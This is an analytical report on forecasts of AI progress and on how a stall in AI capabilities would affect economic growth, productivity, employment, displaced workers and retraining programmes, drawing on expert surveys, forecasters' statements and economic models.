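An older survey of AI researchers, from autumn 2023, got very different answers depending on the wording. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 researchers about two milestones. The first was AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The second was the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and its median date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Since the 2022 survey, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

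### From a date to the chance of a stall

Two forecasters can give the same date for human-level AI and still disagree about whether progress will stall. Suppose both say 2050. One might expect slow, steady improvement throughout, while the other expects progress to continue at its present pace until 2030, stall for fifteen years, and then resume with a new method. An early date does not rule out a stall either, because AI might reach human level in 2032 and improve no further before 2041.

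A forecast date for AGI does put an upper limit on the probability of one kind of stall. Present systems do not meet LEAP's definition of AGI, so if their abilities stopped improving now and stayed flat until 2041, AGI would not exist by then. The LEAP experts' figures therefore imply that the chance of such a stall is at most about 76 per cent. This limit is very loose, because the 76 per cent also includes futures in which wars, bans or slowdowns delay AGI, or in which progress is steady but has not yet reached it. The Metaculus estimate gives a tighter limit over a shorter period, with at most an even chance that a stall beginning now would last until August 2032.

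LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, came closer to asking about a stall. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 28 per cent chance that progress would "plateau" at close to current levels. But the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain that 28 per cent of panellists would choose "slow" would answer 28, even if they were also certain that "slow" would lose the vote. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains the mistake. The institute has since corrected its wording, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now gives the 28 per cent as an expected share of panellists.

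"Slow" progress still meant substantial advances. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In their slow scenario for 2030, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, completes half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes. It must do these tasks as cheaply and reliably as people. By late 2026 AI may have come close to meeting the programming standard, but the household robots are less certain. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032.

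Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave, on average, a 39 per cent probability to the slow scenario, 47 per cent to the moderate one and 14 per cent to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave 45 per cent to the slow scenario. AI experts disagreed most about it, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 16.5 to 60 per cent. A stall is only one way to end up in the slow scenario, so these averages are better read as upper limits on the chance of a stall by 2030. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey.

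In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, reported that 76 per cent of respondents to a survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like the AI100 panel's warning about scaling, this is a judgement about one method and not a prediction of a stall, although commentators still cite it as proof that experts expect a plateau. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since changed how they train models.

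### Individual forecasts

People who follow AI closely disagree as widely as the panels do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil expects scarce data and harder-to-find ideas to hold research back, but still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Erdil defined this as a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other speaker, put the chance above 50 per cent.

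Erdil's two numbers together are more informative about a slowdown than the median is. If they referred to the same milestone, they would imply a chance of about 10 per cent a year until 2029 and only about 4 per cent a year from then until 2040. Those rates would fit the view that the present surge might succeed soon but would probably fade if it did not. The milestones differ somewhat, so this is only a rough indication. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check: AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

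Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed in the autumn of 2026. In February, in an interview with Dario Amodei, Patel repeatedly raised models' inability to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons are the speed of progress in fields where computers can check the answers, METR's findings at Anthropic, and the expectation that automated research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year.

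Patel's change of mind was a reasonable response to dramatic evidence, but a forecast that can move by several years in three months can easily move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their dates that month were correcting an earlier failure to pay attention, and that some overreacted. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised if nothing close to this existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed development.

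Fast progress need not lead to such systems. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs. Lambert expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. On that view, AI could avoid both a stall and an explosion, continuing to improve at familiar work while remaining weak at other things.

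### Forecasts that AI overtook

LEAP's early questions were precise enough to check, and AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts. The table draws on the institute's reports, including LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem? | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Navier–Stokes in September 2026, the Riemann hypothesis in November |
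| Best score on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier | 75% by 2030 | 98% on the hardest tier in 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest task, in METR's tests, that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Experts who gave low probabilities argued that the others needed deep new concepts, and several thought language models would need an entirely new architecture to produce them. Those who gave high probabilities pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that computers can check proofs.

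One solved problem would not prove that the experts had judged badly, because events with a 10 or 20 per cent chance do happen. Two solved problems within three months are much harder to attribute to luck. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Forecasting Research Institute had found the same bias in September 2025, when it reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

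The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report noted that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best score by a single model therefore rose fivefold, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose by perhaps two.

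### Forecasts of faster progress

Several leaders of AI companies, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress. *Introducing LEAP* collects their predictions. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but at the start of 2026 the best models still had trouble reading analogue clocks. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The deadline for that forecast is about a year away.

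Amodei also predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In February 2026, he said this had happened at Anthropic but accepted that it was not yet true overall. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls the prediction "clearly wrong". In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. An error of a year or two hardly matters for a forecast about 2041, but it is several times longer than the six months he had allowed for the coding prediction.

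The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI agents speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and late that year Kokotajlo moved the central estimate to around 2030. In November 2026, after METR reported on Anthropic, the group behind the scenario moved its dates earlier, and Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. The main prediction cannot be scored until the end of that year, but the reversals show how strongly such dates depend on the previous few months of progress.

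In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed a more specific expectation. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs might bring very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for models to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate on tasks of about two and a quarter hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the older trend, but without a great jump, and shifted towards later forecast dates. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, so the expectation was about half a year early and the miss was not a sign of a plateau.

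The forecasts that put AI progress too late are mostly about tests that a computer can mark. Those that put it too early mostly predicted that AI would replace people across a whole field or surpass them at everything. Forecasts for 2041 therefore shouldn't all be corrected in the same direction, since a prediction about mathematics or programming is more likely to prove too slow than one about the end of human work. However, none of these results tests a fifteen-year forecast, and forecasters can be too cautious about every benchmark of 2026 and still be right that progress will slow in the 2030s.

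### Technologies that levelled off

AI progress has slowed before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs of the time worked on small problems, but larger ones had far too many possibilities to search. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI research, and American military funding also shrank. This first "AI winter" lasted until about 1980. A second began around 1987, when companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen.

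Research continued through both AI winters despite the loss of funding and confidence. Expert systems that worked stayed in use, and researchers in the 1980s and 1990s developed neural-network training methods that modern AI still relies on. Another winter could therefore look like a collapse in the industry while the ideas behind the next advance had already been published.

Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, as much because of cost as physics. Concorde, in service from 1976 to 2003, flew at about twice the speed of sound, but it burned so much fuel that only two airlines operated it, with fourteen aircraft between them. Meanwhile, ordinary jets became far more useful. Their fuel use per passenger fell by nearly half between the late 1960s and the 2010s, and the number of airline passengers rose from about 100 million a year in 1960 to more than 4 billion in 2019.

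Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, stopped for a reason that engineers can state exactly. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Each new generation of chips made transistors about 0.7 times as wide. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and clock speed could rise by a factor of 1.4. Power depends on capacitance, voltage squared and clock speed, so each transistor used about half as much (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). Each transistor also took half the area, so the chip got no hotter. Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because very small transistors leak current. At a fixed voltage, the same reduction in size and increase in speed leave power per transistor about the same in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles.

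Desktop processor clock speeds rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Two decades later the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. But manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to do many calculations at once. Graphics chips did this the most, and they later made modern AI possible. The stall in clock speed was therefore a poor guide to what computers could do. Still, clock speeds stopped rising even though engineers had used each generation of computers to design the next, which is a warning for those who expect AI to sustain its own progress.

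These cases cannot be used to estimate a base rate, because they are well known for having levelled off. Solar panels and DNA sequencing, by contrast, became cheaper for decades, and there is no agreed list of technologies from which to count how many stopped improving. Speed is also a single quantity with a known physical limit, whereas AI has many abilities whose limits are unknown.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that requires no choice of comparisons. If the present is a random moment in a period of growth, the chance that growth lasts another *t* years is its age divided by the sum of its age and *t*. If rapid progress in AI began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, it is 14 years old and has a 14 ÷ 29, or 48 per cent, chance of lasting another 15 years. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 gives 29 per cent. Starting from the field's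 founding conference in 1956 gives 82 per cent, but requires ignoring both AI winters.

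## What a stall would mean for growth and productivity

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms would still be far from using everything it can already do. "We could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption," Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) reports that he said much the same that April, when the best models were o3 and Gemini 2.5, and that he expected major changes in medicine, law, education and programming.

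Mollick's figure of ten years is a guess, and he has kept to it even as the models got much better. But the data support the general claim. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14 per cent of the work in the US economy, but people used it for only about a tenth of that work, or roughly 1.4 per cent of all work.

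### What would keep changing

The cost of using a given ability would keep falling. Stanford HAI found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. By then, a much smaller model could match GPT-3.5 on that test. Prices might fall more slowly during a long stall. If a dollar kept buying 40 per cent more compute each year, a job that cost $100 in 2027 would cost less than $1 in 2041. If prices fell by only 15 per cent a year, it would cost about $10.

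Cheaper computing matters most for agents that work for hours. Few employers would pay hundreds of dollars a day for an ordinary office worker to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. A lower price matters much less for a short answer that costs a cent to produce but takes an employee ten minutes to check.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also catch up with the best models. In October 2025 Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months. It may be longer, because Chinese developers make the strongest open models and Amodei estimates that they trail by up to six to twelve months. If the best models stopped improving, even a one-year gap could soon close. Many companies could then sell the same ability at close to its running cost, and a hospital could run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment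 lists the price and accessibility of models among the unknowns that make economic forecasts differ so widely.

Better software around a model can raise its performance without new training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Mollick considers a complete halt the least likely future, but told NAB Amplify that fitting existing models to tools and industries would by itself take another ten years.

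Reorganising firms would probably take longest. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft that drove all the machines. Electric motors could go anywhere in the building, but owners had to rearrange their factories to benefit, and that took decades. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this example in a talk reproduced in survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026).

### Estimating the gain task by task

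Economists often forecast AI's effect by adding up the savings on individual tasks. As long as the savings are small, the rule is simple:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this rule to AI in 2024. Earlier research had classed about 20 per cent of US work as exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumed firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the total. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by about 27 per cent. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so the saving on a task's total cost was 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) calls the estimate deliberately conservative, and the experiments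 behind it used models that are now obsolete.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same method to newer data. It finds that AI could automate at least half of the activities in about 42 per cent of jobs. The International Center for Law and Economics reports Penn Wharton figures in which AI affects 10 per cent of GDP at first and 15 per cent after two decades, as more firms adopt it. Current tools save 25 per cent of labour costs, and better ones might save 40 per cent.

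If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs, the gain is 1.5 per cent at first (10 per cent × 25 per cent × 0.6) and 3.6 per cent in the end. In a stall, the saving would stay at 25 per cent while the affected share kept rising, so the final gain would be 2.25 per cent. A stall would therefore remove more than a third of the eventual gain but almost none of the gain in the early years.

Korinek and colleagues separate what AI can help with from how much people use it:

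productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

They measure the gain per task in natural logarithms, so 0.30 means about 35 per cent more output for the same cost, and 0.80 means more than twice as much. Their scenarios stop at 2030, so the table extends their slowest adoption curve, in which AI's share of the work it affects doubles from 10 to 20 per cent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. In this extension, the share reaches 78 per cent by mid-2041.

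| Case | Tasks AI affects | Share of that work done with AI | Gain per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25% |
| 2041, after a stall in 2026 | 14% | 78% | 0.30 | 2.0% |
| 2041, after a stall in 2026, with more uses found for existing models | 30% | 78% | 0.30 | 4.2% |
| 2041, if AI can help with all cognitive work | 62% | 78% | 0.80 | About 23% |

Wider use alone would therefore make AI's contribution about eight times as large by 2041. The first input could also rise above 14 per cent during a stall, because that figure measures what people already use Claude for, not everything it can do. A stall would still limit how far it could rise, and the gain per task could grow only through better tools and better-organised work. GDP would grow by more than productivity, roughly two and a half times as much in the paper's scenarios, because firms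 invest more when machines take over tasks.

The assumed gain per task may be too high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15 to 30 per cent. Assuming a gain of 15 per cent would cut the figures for 2041 after a stall by about half.

Other economists use higher inputs. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) add up estimates for 65 US industries and find that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.9 percentage points a year for a decade, or about 9 per cent in total, some fourteen times Acemoglu's figure. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) works through a related estimate of 1.3 points of extra GDP growth a year, which would make the US economy $416 billion larger after one year and more than $4 trillion larger after ten. That estimate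 also depends on forecasts of how quickly firms adopt AI, so a stall would not eliminate the whole gain.

### Scenarios with more capable AI

Forecasts of larger growth depend on abilities that AI does not yet have. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) compared three scenarios, business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years, and gave each more than a 10 per cent chance. Under business as usual, growth stays on its historical path and displaced workers move into more productive jobs. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster because labour is no longer scarce, while wages rise at first and then collapse. A stall would keep the economy close to the business-as-usual scenario while it lasted.

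The newer scenarios from Korinek and colleagues run only to 2030. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4 per cent higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15.4 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so economic statistics from before then could not show how much a stall in 2027 would cost.

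*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI can replace people in all work, including research, and the number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions, in which each agent does the work of one to ten people, society spends 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year on computing hardware, and the price of compute falls by 15 per cent a year until it has dropped by 99 per cent.

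GDP grows by 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent in Tool World and an average of 5.8 per cent in Agent World. By 2045 the average Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise this figure. The median difference in growth between the two worlds is 2.6 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 3.8, and compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in about 2 per cent of the simulations, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

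Sytsma intends Agent World as an upper bound and assumes that developers have made the agents safe, that the transition causes no disruption and that an agent can fully substitute for a person. The systems of 2026 fall between the two worlds, since they work as agents but cannot replace people in most jobs. If they improved no further, growth would probably stay closer to the Tool World level, because in the simulations growth improves only slightly when agents make up 10 to 50 per cent of the research workforce. The largest gains come only when agents make up at least 90 per cent.

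Economists expect a smaller difference. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast annual growth of 2 per cent by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 3.5 per cent if it is rapid, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. AI experts forecast 5.3 per cent in the rapid case. Even the slow scenario assumed further advances, so neither group forecast growth after a complete stall.

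### Growth of 2 per cent through 150 years of invention

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, as Jones points out in an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones thinks this is because each technology eventually runs out of easy improvements. New ones may therefore have kept growth from falling below 2 per cent without raising it.

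If AI is the latest in this line, a stall could let growth fall below 2 per cent once firms had finished adopting existing AI, unless another technology took over. Adoption might take a long time. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) describes a pattern in which a major technology brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth as it spreads, then a slowdown once it is everywhere. If AI followed that pattern, the worst effects of a stall in the late 2020s would come around 2050.

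Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* why even very rapid technical progress can have a limited effect on growth. Today's desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks "weak links". Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Jones calculates that an unlimited free supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

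How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If AI provides unlimited amounts of some tasks while the inputs to all the others stay the same, then for ε below 1:

output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks)^(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

Suppose AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and other inputs (ε) is 0.2, output rises by only 19 per cent, as in an illustrative calculation by Jones that Conversable Economist reports. If ε is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, output doubles. Moving the freed workers into the remaining tasks would raise output further. The evidence on ε is thin, and estimates range from below 0.5 to above 1, so economists who agree about what AI will be able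 to do can still disagree widely about how much output would be lost in a stall.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of economic change will depend on how quickly AI spreads. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took several decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products and getting organisations to change how they work. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up organisational change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. As an example of how slowly AI is spreading, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

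On this view, a stall would change little for the first several years, because organisations would still be catching up with existing models. It might even help some of them. Today, a hospital that takes three years to approve an AI system ends up with one several generations old, whereas in a stall the approved system would still be among the best. Employers could also write training courses and safety standards without having to revise them every few months.

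Soft Machines' *The economic impact of AI* describes a similar future, "Excel in prose", in which language models automate routine writing and reading much as spreadsheets automated bookkeeping. Productivity growth recovers after a delay and perhaps doubles to the rate of the 1990s. Most growth forecasts from banks and consultants do not assume AGI either, as AEI notes, so a stall would not by itself invalidate them. A stall would matter more if the forecasts assume steady improvement in existing tools.

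The weakness of the normal-technology view is that diffusion depends partly on ability. A firm may hold back because AI makes too many mistakes, and a better model would remove that obstacle without the firm having to reorganise. A system that could do a remote worker's whole job would require firms to adapt far less than a chatbot that helps with parts of it. A stall would therefore probably slow diffusion too, and sooner in programming, where people take up new tools quickly, than in hospitals.

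### The value of abilities AI does not yet have

Most of AI's economic value could lie in abilities it does not yet have. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI can do some of them instantly. If it does eight, the job takes two hours, and a worker can complete five times as many jobs as without AI. If it does nine, the worker can complete ten times as many, so automating the ninth task doubles output. If AI does all ten, the worker's time no longer limits output at all. An AI that stalled at eight tasks would still be useful, but most of the possible gain would be lost.

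There is some historical support for this argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. Automating a task brings almost no gain at first, because firms switch when a machine costs about the same as a person. The gain comes later, as the machine gets cheaper and better much faster than people do. But if machines keep doing the same set of tasks, improving them raises productivity less and less, because the tasks still done by people limit output.

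This suggests that falling prices could not make up for a permanent stall in ability. But freezing all automation is a much harsher assumption than a stall in AI, during which other machines would keep improving and firms would still be adopting existing models. The 87 per cent figure is also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

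In the same model, a stall that ends by 2041 causes a much smaller loss. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says that output in such papers is just 4 per cent higher by 2040. A stall could not reduce output by much more than that by then. But if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model would become infinite around 2060. No real economy could reach that point, but a stall on this path would cause a far larger loss.

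GDP would also understate the loss. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research into cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than higher incomes. Soft Machines is more cautious, because in its "Excel in prose" scenario biology is too poorly understood for language models to offer a shortcut. Even in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the economy's stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because much research still depends on physical work. If AI then stopped improving, the extra research effort would still make the stock about 10 per cent larger, but only after decades.

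## What a stall would mean for jobs, education and public adjustment

How much workers suffer from a new technology depends on how quickly it replaces jobs as well as how many it eventually replaces. An insurance company that needs half as many clerks can wait for people to retire if it has fifteen years to make the change, but has to lay people off if it has only two. A stall would slow the pace, because firms would still be fitting existing systems into their work but no stronger ones would arrive to take over further tasks. It would probably also reduce the total number of jobs replaced.

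### The same loss over five years or fifteen

If AI eliminated 20 per cent of US jobs, about 32 million would go, because employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers lay off or discharge about 20 million people in an ordinary year. The main federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, funds training for roughly 200,000 people a year.

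| | Over five years | Over fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all jobs lost each year | 4% | 1.3% |
| Number lost each year | 6.4 million | 2.1 million |
| Rise in yearly layoffs, if every lost job means a layoff | 32% | 11% |
| Displaced workers for each federal training place | 32 | 11 |

The Bureau's count of displaced workers is a closer comparison than ordinary turnover, next to which even the faster loss looks manageable. Most people who lose a job in normal times can look for another of the same kind, but AI would be removing that kind of job everywhere. From 2021 to 2023, 2.6 million people, or under 900,000 a year, lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved or no longer needed them. The yearly loss from AI would be more than twice as large if spread over fifteen years and about seven times as large if spread over five, although it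 would include some people who had only just started their jobs, whom the Bureau's count leaves out.

Retirement accounts for much of the difference between the two speeds. It lets an occupation shrink slowly without layoffs, which protects people who already have jobs much better than people looking for their first one. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 per cent of an occupation's workers retire each year. An occupation that shrinks by 1.3 per cent a year can avoid layoffs by hiring only about half as many newcomers as before. One that shrinks by 4 per cent a year hires nobody and still has to lay off 1.5 per cent of its workers each year.

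The example ignores new jobs, which could offset some or all of the losses, and it spreads the losses evenly. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026) instead predicts a long series of transitions that will take years, and probably decades, in total but will sometimes be rapid for the people in a particular role. An average loss of 1.3 per cent could include a call-centre industry that loses a third of its staff in two years.

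Job losses also cluster in particular places. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, estimates that AI makes 9.3 million US jobs vulnerable, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how adoption proceeds. If half of the fifteen-year loss fell on areas with a fifth of the country's jobs, those areas would lose 3.3 per cent of their jobs a year, nearly the national rate in the five-year case.

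A simple count also treats junior jobs like any others, but entry-level jobs train people as well as getting work done, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review points out. This training matters particularly for people without degrees. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) counts nearly 11 million US workers without a four-year degree in "gateway" occupations that are highly exposed to AI. These occupations have let such workers build skills and move into better-paid work.

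### How long workers' losses last

Losing a long-held job lowers a worker's earnings for decades. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the early 1980s, and found that six years later they still earned about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings when unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. Rapid displacement would tend to raise unemployment, so each worker who lost a job could lose more income than in a slow transition.

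Gradual decline does less damage. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues studied Swedish workers whose occupations shrank unexpectedly after the mid-1980s and found that they lost about 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings over the following 28 years. Many changed occupation in time or stayed until they retired.

Young people adapt more easily if other work is available. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switching city by city, eliminating one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later groups of young women were just as likely to work, mostly as secretaries or in restaurants. Women already working as operators did worse, and ten years later they were less likely to have a job.

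The surge of Chinese imports after 2000 suggests that even slow job losses can do lasting damage. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) cites estimates that the surge eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007. That is under 300,000 a year, about a seventh of the rate in the fifteen-year example. But the losses were concentrated in a limited number of manufacturing towns, where David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found employment still depressed in 2019. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and two colleagues describe an AI scenario in which 3 million Americans are out of work at any given time. Elmendorf thinks most, but not all, people who lose jobs to AI over the next couple of decades will find new work.

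### Whether retraining could keep up

At the present scale of federal training, even the fifteen-year loss would leave about ten in eleven displaced workers without a training place, though some would not need one. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey estimates that roughly 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending partly on how fast firms automate. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. The rest, about 940,000 people a year, would be nearly five times the number of federal training places.

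More training places would not help much if the courses did not work. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*, a Brookings analysis found that sixty years of federal training programmes had produced no statistically significant rise in participants' employment or pay. But in randomised trials, programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular local employers have raised earnings by more than 10 per cent. These programmes take years to expand, but they would be easier to run if AI's abilities were stable, because they depend on knowing which skills those employers will want in a few years.

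RAISE US, a non-profit organisation led by the former governors Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, is testing new approaches in four states. Chalfant reports in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that RAISE US has raised over $500 million, some of it from AI developers. Its target is $1 billion, or about $470 for each person displaced in one year of the slower example and $156 in the faster one. The money is meant for finding out what works, and RAISE US plans to judge the pilots by whether people get jobs and keep them. The results will take years, so governments could use them only if the change were slow enough.

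### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

AI has not caused mass layoffs. Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The bank attributes 208,000 US job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. That is about 0.3 per cent of all layoffs in the period. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion.

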